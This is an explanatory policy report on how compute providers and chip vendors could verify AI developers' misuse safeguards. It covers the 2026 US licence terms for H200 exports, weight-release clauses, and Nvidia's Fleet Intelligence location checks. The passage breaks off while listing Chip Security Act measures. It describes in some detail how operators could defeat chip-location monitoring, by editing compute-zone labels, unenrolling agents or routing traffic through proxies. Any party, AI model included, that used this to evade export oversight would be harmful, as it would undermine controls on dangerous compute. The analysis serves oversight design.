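# Which misuse safeguards a compute provider could verify as a condition of service

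## What a compute provider can see, demand and refuse

Large AI models need thousands of specialised chips, both for training and for serving users. A compute provider supplies this computing power, either by selling the chips (a chip vendor, such as Nvidia) or by renting out access to them (a cloud provider, such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services). Its customers include AI developers, the companies that train models or serve them to others. Since 2023 several researchers have argued that compute providers are well placed to check on developers, roughly as banks check on account holders. Providers could use that position to make safeguards against misuse a condition of service. Misuse here means deliberately using a model to cause harm, for instance to break into a hospital's network or to work on a biological weapon.

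Suppose a developer wants 50,000 chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days. On the same assumptions, 50,000 chips would finish that run in 108 days, so this is an order for a very large model. The provider agrees to supply the chips if the developer has four safeguards.

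- Security for the model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy can run it elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. The misuse in view starts with theft, by a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.
- Deployment through a monitored API. Outsiders reach the model only through a server that keeps the weights private and screens requests and answers. This is aimed at the person who has no copy and asks the developer's own service for help with an attack.
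- Identity checks on end users, the people and organisations that use the model. The usual name for such procedures is know your customer, or KYC. Without them, someone whom the developer has banned can open a new account the same afternoon, and investigators may never learn who asked.
- A commitment not to release the weights. Publication hands everyone what a thief would have had to steal, and nobody can recall the copies.

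The safeguards depend on one another. An API filter does nothing about leaked weights, and a ban does little if the developer doesn't know whom it has banned. The safeguards also leave much misuse untouched, because conditions on a 50,000-chip order affect the largest models and their developers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons of mass destruction, may not take exceptional amounts of computing.

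### Four places to stand

How much of this a provider can check depends on what it supplies.

| Position | What the provider sees | What it does not see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor after a sale | The buyer, the quantity, the stated purpose | What the chips run; resale or relocation, unless the chips report where they are | Refuse the next order, report |
| Infrastructure rental | Account and payment details, chip type and hours, power draw, network traffic | Code, data, the model's safeguards, its end users | Refuse, reduce or suspend the account, report |
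| Managed model hosting | The model in operation, with requests and answers as far as privacy terms allow | Copies of the model elsewhere; often the person behind a business customer's request | Block requests, withdraw one model, suspend, report |
| Developer with its own data centres | Everything, but it is inspecting itself | Nothing technical; what is missing is an outsider | Only what it chooses to do to itself |

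A chip vendor knows most just before it ships its chips, because many of them then pass through server builders, distributors and small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under US export rules, the vendor is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it knows of a plan to divert the chips. It must still ask questions if there are warning signs, and it may not deliberately avoid finding out. They find customer checks useful before export but useless for ongoing monitoring. They rate checking a buyer's declared purpose against its line of business as low in effectiveness, because a front company with a plausible business will pass.

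In infrastructure rental, the customer, or tenant, runs its own software on the provider's machines. The provider needs usage records for billing, and Heim and colleagues judge that it can probably use them to tell large-scale training from serving. It normally cannot inspect code or data, and providers design their services that way because customers want it. The provider hosting the developer with 50,000 chips therefore knows how well it guards its own buildings, network and firmware, but not which of the developer's staff can download the weights. It cannot see the misuse filter or the end users.

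In managed model hosting, the provider itself runs the developer's model and sells access to it, so it can apply its own filter. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found commercial components in production for fifteen of them. That readiness holds only where the company serving the model cooperates and the hostile user has low to medium skill. Ansari also notes that customer checks for training concern a few large companies running long jobs, while a service that answers requests receives enormous numbers of them, many generated by programs.

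A developer that owns its data centres has no outside compute provider, so the only independent company left in its supply chain is the chip vendor, which sees the least of what the developer does. Heim and colleagues worry that when one firm is both developer and provider, the two sides have a strong incentive to collude on false reports. They suggest direct inspections by a regulator and schemes for whistleblowers. The same worry applies, though less strongly, to a cloud provider that has invested in its customer.

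### Where the idea comes from

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted an idea from banking. They proposed that the US government require cloud providers to establish who their largest customers are, who owns them and roughly what they want the computing for. The requirement would apply from a threshold of total operations. Providers would count chip-hours, set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without completing the checks. The paper also briefly suggested that, if the US government made AI companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, providers could confirm that a customer followed safe-development practices and cybersecurity standards before granting access. Egan and Heim conceded that a customer's statement of planned use is hard to verify.

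The 2024 paper widened this into four roles. As a securer, the provider protects the premises, hardware and network that host a model. As a record keeper, it records who used how much computing, which helps investigators after an incident. As a verifier, it checks identities and claims, for example whether a customer that says it is training several small models is really training one big one. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws access.

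Heim and colleagues rated record keeping highly feasible, since cloud providers already do it. They thought ordinary cloud security would probably hold against opportunistic attackers if the customer did its part, but not against well-resourced experts. Verification matters most for misuse safeguards, and it had the largest gap in their assessment. It looked workable for a customer's identity and the size of its workload, but impossible for finer matters, such as whether a particular safety test took place, without access to code and data.

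Both papers focus mainly on government rules, and the main one in the 2024 paper, US Executive Order 14110, is no longer in force. But Heim and colleagues also observed that a provider could write safety conditions into its own terms of service and enforce them itself, which requires a contract but no statute.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that clouds could monitor content for misuse on the necessary scale, legally or commercially, and cites the objection that know-your-customer (KYC) checks for clouds conflict with privacy regimes. These are strong objections to a cloud provider reading the traffic of thousands of tenants, but much weaker ones to a provider asking one very large customer for an outside security test, which involves no private messages.

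### Four grades of evidence

A contract can list four safeguards even though the provider has checked only one and has just the developer's word for the rest. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as one that is precise enough to be false and whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence, which need not be a mathematical proof. It calls a claim asserted as true without justification an assumption. A compute provider can usefully sort the evidence into four grades.

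- Observed: the provider sees the fact itself, as a landlord reads the electricity meter in the hall. A cloud observes how many chips an account used last night.
- Tested: an outsider examines it, as a gas engineer inspects the boiler. A security firm tries to break into the developer's network.
- Technically proved: hardware or mathematics shows it. The chip in a bank card answers the shop's terminal with a signature that a forged card cannot produce. AI chips can do something similar through attestation, a statement signed by a key inside the chip that says which chip it is and what software it has loaded.
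- Declared: the customer says so, as a tenant signs a form stating that there is no dog.

Fraud can defeat an inspection. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme replaced servers that were already gone with dummies bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

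Technical proof is harder to fake but narrow. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware-backed receipts that could show particular misuse safeguards were in place while a model was serving requests. Such a receipt would show that a safeguard ran, but testing would still be needed to find out how well it works.

"Tested" can also mean very different things, so a provider that demands "an independent audit" without naming an assurance level is not demanding much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits of AI companies into four such levels. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks with the model and a limited set of documents, and take the company's statements largely at face value. They can catch glaring gaps but not deliberate concealment. At the next level, auditors spend months reviewing internal records and interviewing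 staff. They can find sloppiness and gaps between written policy and daily practice, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the next, both small next to the price of 50,000 chips. Only the top two levels are meant to uncover most deliberate deception. The highest includes hardware attestation and unannounced inspections. Neither level was feasible as of January 2026.

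### Existing, working, staying

A provider could verify that a developer's misuse filter exists, that it catches misuse, or that it is still switched on months later. A document or an attestation may be enough to show that the filter exists. To find out whether it catches misuse, somebody has to send the model hostile requests and count how many get through. Confirming that it is still on takes repeated checks, because developers change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on no longer hold.

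Identity checks raise the same three questions: whether a written procedure exists, whether it stops a forged passport, and whether staff keep applying it when sign-ups surge. The commitment not to release weights is different because it has no performance to test and depends only on the company keeping it. No instrument can show what a company will do next year, so the evidence is still the company's own declaration. The provider may notice a breach, but only once the weights are out.

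Timing makes this worse for chip vendors. When the developer orders its 50,000 chips, the model they will train does not yet exist, and neither do its weights or its filter. Before shipping, the vendor can have someone test the security of the building and the network, but for most other safeguards it can only collect promises. A cloud provider can check again during training and before launch, if the contract allows it.

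### Refuse, suspend, report

The provider has three main sanctions. It can refuse service until the developer shows that it meets the conditions. It can suspend service, or take a milder step such as cutting the number of chips or switching off a workload. It can also report the customer to the authorities.

Cloud providers routinely close accounts, but Heim and colleagues considered it impossible for them to single out one model without seeing the customer's code or data. If a provider that only rents out compute learns that one of a developer's models has lost its filter, it may therefore have to either do nothing or shut down everything the developer runs, including lawful products. Developers can estimate how likely such a shutdown is. In managed hosting, the provider can withdraw just the affected model.

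The effect of refusing a customer also depends on what that customer can get elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer turned away by one provider can split its computing among several providers or countries, and that no provider's records cover the others' machines or computers on the customer's own premises. For training, Heim and colleagues argued that if the threshold sits just above today's models and the next generation needs ten times the computing, an evader would have to spread one run over more than ten providers without anyone noticing. That seems persuasive for a single giant run, but it helps little with serving, where each copy of a model can work independently. Providers could share information about customers, but Egan and Heim caution that US antitrust law may restrict this.

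Reporting needs a provider willing to do it, and the banking precedent is discouraging. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. A provider that sets its own conditions faces no such penalty for overlooking a large customer's breach.

All three sanctions weaken once chips or model weights have left the provider's control. A cloud can shut off access at any stage, but a vendor cannot take back chips it has exported or control their use, as Egan and Heim stressed. The vendor can still refuse further orders, which matters to a developer that expects to need more chips. Copied weights are a harder problem, because controls that exist only at the large clouds cannot reach a model that anyone can download, a limit Ansari also acknowledges.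 If the developer published the weights itself, suspending its service may deter other companies but does not recover the weights. If someone stole them, suspension punishes the developer for a theft it suffered and does not stop the thief from running the copy.

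## The 2026 licence terms for selling H200 chips to China

The US government has already made a promise about model weights one of the terms of a chip sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that decides on export licences, introduced this in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. Previously, BIS presumed that it would refuse to let Nvidia sell its H200, a data-centre chip from 2023, to China. Now it reviews each application individually, provided that the seller certifies that a list of conditions is met. Several of these conditions concern what the buyer does with the chips after they arrive.

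The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H200 performs roughly 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. AMD's MI325X also qualifies. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so BIS still refuses by default when a Chinese-owned company wants the same chips for a data centre in another country. Even under the easier review, BIS may refuse a licence to a seller that makes every required certification.

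### What the seller certifies

Some conditions protect American supply. For example, the seller must show that, for any given chip, it has exported at most half as much computing power to China and Macau as it has shipped to US customers. The conditions on how the chips are used are sorted below by grade of evidence.

| Condition | What BIS receives | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are what the seller says they are | A certificate from a US laboratory that tested samples | Tested |
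| No military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use | The seller's confirmation | Declared |
| The buyer screens its own customers | The buyer's description of its KYC procedures, passed on by the seller | Declared |
| The buyer discloses its remote users | A list of intended tenants located in, or owned from, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela | Declared |
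| The site is secure | The seller's description of the buyer's physical security | Declared |
| Model weights stay with disclosed users, if the buyer rents out the chips | The seller's assurance, obtained from the buyer if necessary | Declared |

The laboratory test is the only one of these that involves an outsider. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test there, and hold no stake in the seller or the buyer. It picks a representative sample from a batch and checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. This would catch a company shipping a better chip under the H200's name. But the laboratory finishes before the chips leave the country, so its test, the strongest evidence in the application, can't show how anyone uses them.

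BIS describes stricter customer checks in its introduction to the rule than it requires in the binding text. According to the introduction, the buyer "will employ rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures". Under the certification, the seller only has to obtain and submit a description of those procedures, so a buyer with well-written procedures but nobody to apply them would pass.

The list of remote users is more useful because it contains names. BIS can compare them with its lists of restricted companies, and an investigator who later finds another Chinese tenant in the buyer's billing records can ask why it was not listed. But the seller lists intended users when it applies, tenants change afterwards, and the Chinese buyer holds the billing records.

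The security condition covers only physical security. A buyer could describe excellent fences and guards and still have the weights of every model on its premises copied over the network.

BIS decides how strictly to check all this. It undertakes to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by whatever methods it finds appropriate, and it sets no schedule of inspections. It estimates 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of form-filling in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Sellers will surely spend longer than that gathering the facts, but BIS would probably have estimated more time if it expected detailed documentation on every tenant. A seller can apply first and certify later, as long as the certification arrives before the chips leave.

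### The clause on model weights

The condition closest to a misuse safeguard applies when the buyer, or a user of the chips, offers infrastructure for rent. The seller must then verify that the buyer or its tenants keep out military and weapons users. The seller must also verify that they do not pass weights trained on the chips to an end user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS", and that they give no barred party remote access, directly or indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips.

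BIS uses the word "verify" for this condition, which is stronger than its wording for most of the others, but it lets the seller verify through the buyer. In practice, the seller asks the buyer, and the evidence is a declaration about a third company's future conduct that the buyer passes on.

Read literally, the "or" in the clause would forbid a transfer even to a disclosed user unless BIS had also authorised it, but it more likely means that either disclosure or authorisation is enough. A company that trains on its own H200s and rents out none of them falls outside the clause, even if it publishes every model it makes. BIS sets no minimum share of the training, so it is unclear whether the clause applies if a developer does most of the training on other chips and only the last week on H200s. The clause does not mention publication, but in the ordinary sense of the words, everyone who downloads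 a published model is an end user not disclosed in the licence.

The ban on remote access could extend to a tenant's own users. If a tenant trains a chatbot on H200s and opens it to the public, a single user who works for a barred company could put the tenant in breach, even with a free account. To prevent that, the tenant would have to check who its users are and where they work. Nvidia would be vouching for those checks without having a contract with the tenant.

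### A tenant publishes its model

Suppose a Chinese cloud provider buys 10,000 H200s under such a licence and rents 4,000 of them to a start-up that appears on the list of remote users. The start-up trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

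The H200 computes about as fast as the H100, so under Heim and colleagues' assumptions the run takes about 85 days on 4,000 chips. The start-up then posts the weights on a public model-sharing site.

Nvidia notices nothing during those 85 days. The cloud provider sees 4,000 busy chips and, at the end, a large outgoing file. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, and a one-gigabit-per-second line can transfer them in about 19 minutes. Limits on outgoing data could slow the copy, but the start-up made the model and has ordinary reasons to move it, such as keeping a backup or serving it from another data centre. So the cloud provider most likely learns of the release from the start-up's announcement, on the same day as Nvidia and BIS.

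The release is therefore easy to notice, but showing that it broke the licence terms is much harder, because someone has to connect the published weights with these particular chips. A weights file contains no serial number of the hardware that produced it. The start-up may name its hardware in a technical report, as developers often do, but if it knows about the clause, it can leave this out or say that it trained on older Nvidia stock, on Chinese chips, or in a data centre abroad.

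The best evidence is probably the cloud provider's billing records. The inference is fairly strong if they show that the start-up rented enough chips for long enough just before the release, and the start-up had little other computing power. It is weak for a large company with several data centres and a mixture of chips. The cloud provider has little reason to volunteer the records, since a breach by its tenant puts its own supply of chips at risk.

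A record made during training could in principle work better. The chips could sign a short fingerprint of the weights at intervals, and the developer could later show how those fingerprints lead up to the finished model. BIS does not ask for this, and even if it did, a developer could train the model a little further on other chips, after which the published weights would no longer match the last fingerprint. An investigator who obtained the earlier weights could probably still see the resemblance.

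If BIS establishes a breach, the cloud provider can close the account, Nvidia can refuse the next order, and BIS can revoke the licence or seek a penalty. The model-sharing site can take the file down, but none of these steps removes the copies that strangers made in the first few hours.

### Private transfers, and what a better promise would look like

If the start-up instead publishes nothing and sends one copy to a military laboratory, the cloud provider sees the same 140 gigabytes leave, but no announcement follows. Nobody finds out unless an employee talks or somebody notices that the laboratory's system answers suspiciously like the start-up's model. If BIS did find out, it could order the laboratory to delete the file, but it could never confirm that no other copy existed. For the provider, a private transfer is worse than publication because publication at least makes the broken promise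 public.

A compute provider that wants a non-release commitment from the developer with 50,000 chips has the same two problems, but it can avoid the third one, tracing. BIS tied its clause to weights "trained on" the licensed chips, presumably because its authority here rests on the export of those chips. In a private contract, the provider can instead ask for a promise about named models, or about every model the developer trains above a certain size, wherever it trains them. Publishing a covered model would then be enough to prove a breach, and nobody would have to work out which chips trained it.

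The contract would also need to define what counts as a release. A smaller model trained to imitate the original might have much of its ability without containing any of its weights. An employee might leak the weights, or a thief might post them, and a developer that wanted to publish them all along could blame a leak. The provider could limit that excuse by also requiring an outside test of the developer's security, which would at least show how plausible an accidental leak was.

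Even with better wording, how far a provider can rely on the commitment depends on what the developer would lose by breaking it. A company that earns its revenue by selling access to its model already has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, so the promise adds little. The promise would matter most for developers that have published their earlier models and attract customers that way, but they also have the most to gain from breaking it. A provider can look up a developer's release history in an afternoon, and that history is probably a better guide than a signed promise to whether the developer will keep the weights private.

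### The control on weights that BIS created and removed

A year before the H200 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried to control model weights directly. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an entry for them to the US list of controlled goods and technology, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. Exporters use a product's ECCN to look up whether it needs a licence. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarises the entry as covering closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

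4E091 would not have covered the start-up's model, both because training used about a sixteenth of the threshold number of operations and because the weights were no longer closed after publication. The control was aimed at private transfers of the very largest models and did not stop developers from publishing. The H200 clause has no size threshold, and on the ordinary reading publication is a breach. However, exporters of a model trained in the United States could apply 4E091 without knowing which chips had trained it. They needed to know only the number of operations and whether the weights were published.

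BIS also issued a new "red flag" for US cloud providers, according to Faegre Drinker. A red flag is a warning sign in official guidance that should prompt an exporter to ask questions. This one concerned providers that train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. Such a provider knows who the customer is and that the weights are being transferred, because it transfers them itself. It knows far less when a tenant runs its own software and copies a file.

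The control was never really tested, so there is no evidence on whether BIS could have detected an unlicensed transfer. The 2025 rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricts remote access to AI chips by Chinese-owned companies.

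### Licences, shipments and checks since January

Nvidia resisted the customer-screening (KYC) condition early on. The Standard's *Nvidias AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump* cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Washington was willing to approve a sale to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, but that Nvidia had not accepted the condition as drafted. Nvidia described itself as an intermediary between the US government and the customers, who would have to comply. This position is understandable because Nvidia cannot see into its customers' data centres, but it rejects the role that proposals for provider-imposed safeguards give to chip vendors.

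BIS still approved large sales. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records, which are normally confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips. BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications by 11 May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

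In March, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) described talks about a cap on each buyer that would count Nvidia and AMD chips together. The records in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) show approvals of 75,000 Nvidia chips for ByteDance and 75,000 AMD chips for one of its subsidiaries. They show the same pattern at Tencent, another Chinese internet company. Either officials dropped the idea of a combined cap or they counted a parent and its subsidiary as two buyers.

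Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centres. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports". By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

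Beijing, which restricted imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, seems to have held up deliveries. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would work out to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either most of the stock was not in that quarter's revenue or the estimate is too high. If the estimate is even roughly right, many chips spent months somewhere other than the data centre whose security the seller had described to BIS.

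The most direct test of the paperwork came in November, when the *New York Times* visited the listed address of New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that BIS had approved to assemble H200s into servers. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), the reporters found an empty office with wires hanging from the ceiling, in a building whose managers had no record of the company. Corporate records linked two of New Matrix's main owners to companies connected with an investment firm that BIS had put on its restricted list in 2024. New Matrix was the second approved company that the newspaper had found with no visible presence at its address.

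None of this proves that chips were diverted, and an empty office may have an innocent explanation. But visiting the address is about the simplest check possible, and either BIS did not do it or the result did not affect its decision. BIS told the newspaper that it reviews every application carefully for national security risks, and pointed to $324 million in penalties in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement officers this year. The penalties predate the H200 rule, so they are weak evidence of how BIS enforces these terms.

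According to unnamed people cited in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), Kessler pushed staff to speed up approvals, in some cases over the objections of other government departments.

### The arguments over the terms

Kessler publicly defended the rule in a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) statement, saying that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia chips remain customers, and that a licence gives Washington some say over how they are used. The second point has some merit, because a seller that files a false certificate breaks export law, and BIS can revoke a licence far more easily than it can prosecute a smuggler. Even an unverified list of tenants gives an investigator a place to start.

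FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, contends that China is buying time to move more fully to its own chips. Beijing's import limits fit that reading better than Kessler's, since a government that wanted to depend on Nvidia would be unlikely to leave the chips in Hong Kong. Lawmakers and expert witnesses at a January hearing did not expect China to overtake the United States in AI soon, but they all warned about wider access to advanced chips (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026). A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would require licences for certain chip exports (Roll Call, *chip export bill advances in house foreign affairs*, 2026).

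Critics also object that BIS approved sales to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. These approvals do not necessarily contradict the ban on military users, because the certification relies on BIS's own restricted list and definitions of a military user, and the Pentagon keeps a separate list. The certification therefore depends heavily on how well BIS maintains its list, since a seller can honestly certify that a buyer is not on it even if the only reason is that nobody has updated it. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained in July that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

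The US government also earns money from the sales because, according to Stanciuc, Nvidia agreed to give it 25% of the revenue. The agency that should turn away doubtful buyers is therefore part of a government that loses income whenever it does. A cloud provider with one very large customer has a similar conflict of interest.

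## Nvidia's requirement that foreign cloud firms prove where chips are

The H200 terms leave a chip vendor with little to check once the chips have shipped. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there.

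No statute obliged Nvidia to impose this requirement, so it is a real example of a vendor attaching a continuing condition to its sales. When Nvidia first described the software in December 2025, it was optional, and Nvidia promoted it as a way for customers to spot overheating and failing chips early. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that calls the new policy a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

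Nvidia announced the requirement without giving a start date, defining "neocloud" or stating a penalty for refusing. It can presumably press companies to comply by withholding future supply or partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays an earlier report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. Some customers will readily comply. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, who would adopt the tool "by all means" if promising to use it helped get chips approved.

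The 100,000 chips are a small share of what Nvidia sells (BIS had approved nearly nine times as many for China alone by May). They were also enrolled while the tool was optional, and smugglers have little reason to enroll voluntarily. The requirement also doesn't cover companies that buy chips for their own use, or the server builders and resellers who handle chips before they reach a cloud firm.

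Still, software of this kind would probably have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment. A dummy server with a copied serial-number sticker can fool a visitor, but it contains no chip that could produce a signature. The genuine chip could still sign from Shenzhen, so an auditor also needs to know where the signature came from.

### Timing a signed reply

One way to find out relies on the speed of light.

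1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a key that never leaves the chip, and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
4. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

The operator cannot prepare the answer in advance because the number is random. The key is inside the chip, so a computer near the server cannot answer for the chip. It can only forward the number to the chip and wait for the answer, which takes as long as the chip's actual distance requires.

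Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Each extra millisecond adds 100 km. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the customer says the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away.

| Round trip | Greatest distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Singapore, southern Malaysia, nearby parts of Indonesia; too quick for Kuala Lumpur |
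| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen |
| 60 ms | 6,000 km | Kuala Lumpur or almost anywhere in China |

A cautious auditor would allow for faster links, since microwaves and hollow-core fibre carry signals at close to 300,000 km a second. At that speed, the 10-millisecond limit corresponds to a distance of 1,500 km. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is still out of range at roughly 2,000 km from Singapore.

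The method can confirm that a chip is nearby but can rarely prove that it is far away. Indirect cable routes, router queues and the time the chip needs to sign all delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. An operator can slow a reply down but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. An auditor could subtract a typical signing time to avoid failing honest customers, but every millisecond subtracted in error takes 100 km off the chip's estimated distance.

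Results also depend on the number and location of servers. If the nearest one were in Tokyo, a chip in Kuala Lumpur would need at least 53 milliseconds to reply, which would show only that it was within a circle around Tokyo that includes nearly all of China. With several servers, the auditor can narrow the location to the area where the circles overlap. Sites near a border are the hardest to verify. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server in Hanoi could show that a chip there was outside China only if the whole exchange, including signing, took less than 1.5 milliseconds.

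A location check that relies on chips responding to messages cannot detect a chip that is switched off, so it would have missed the boxed H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. It also cannot distinguish a chip that is broken or in storage from one running behind a firewall in Shenzhen, because none of them responds. The auditor therefore needs a deadline after which a missing response counts as a failure, and someone to inspect in person.

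### What Fleet Intelligence actually records

Reuters reported that Nvidia's software uses this kind of timing. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, the software estimates a chip's location from the delay when the chip communicates with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* adds that the software also uses the chips' confidential-computing features, which include cryptographic signing. Nvidia did not formally confirm to Tom's Hardware that the software could determine where a chip is.

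Nvidia's technical documentation, which dates from before the November announcement, describes something weaker. It treats identity and location quite differently.

Nvidia uses attestation to verify a chip's identity. An agent, a small program on the customer's server, collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration. The chip signs them, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This happens daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so Fleet Intelligence can monitor its temperature but cannot attest its identity.

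Operators label a machine's location by assigning it to a "compute zone", which represents a region or a data centre. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the zone is an optional setting that the operator types in when enrolling the machine. Nvidia's *Inventory* includes a reminder to set it, because the machine otherwise appears as "Unassigned". Customers can also edit a zone's GPS coordinates, according to Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging*.

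So an operator could move a rack from Johor to Shenzhen without changing the label, and the chips would still pass the documented checks because they and their firmware are genuine. Under the four grades of evidence, the chips' location is only declared, although their identity is technically proved.

Nvidia may know more than this. Its servers presumably receive the internet address from which each agent connects, although according to Nvidia's *Configuration*, the operator can route the traffic through a proxy, which would substitute its own address. The agent also has an address from which to fetch a nonce, a number used only once, so Nvidia already seems to have what it needs for a timed exchange. It could be timing replies on its own servers without telling anyone, perhaps to keep the details from smugglers. But the release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.6 in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*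 list no location check, though version 1.5 does measure delays between agent and server for troubleshooting.

The same version lets customers request an inventory report as a PDF signed with an Nvidia certificate. A BIS official could confirm that nobody had altered the PDF since Nvidia issued it. If the report placed the chips in Johor based on a compute zone, Nvidia's signature would give credibility to a location the customer had typed in.

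The operator also controls the agent. By default, the agent attests the chips every 24 hours, but the operator can turn this off in the settings or unenrol the machine with a single command, after which it stops reporting. These features are sensible in an optional maintenance tool, but if the tool is mandatory and meant to prevent smuggling, Nvidia would have to follow up every gap in reporting, and it has not explained how it will. Nvidia may well tighten the software before the requirement takes effect. Until it describes a location check that an operator cannot edit, an auditor should treat the reported location as the customer's unverified claim.

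### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress want to make location checks compulsory. They introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the draft provides for three ways to track advanced chips:

- Inspection of the facility. This counts as tested evidence, if the inspector is independent and knows a real server from a dummy.
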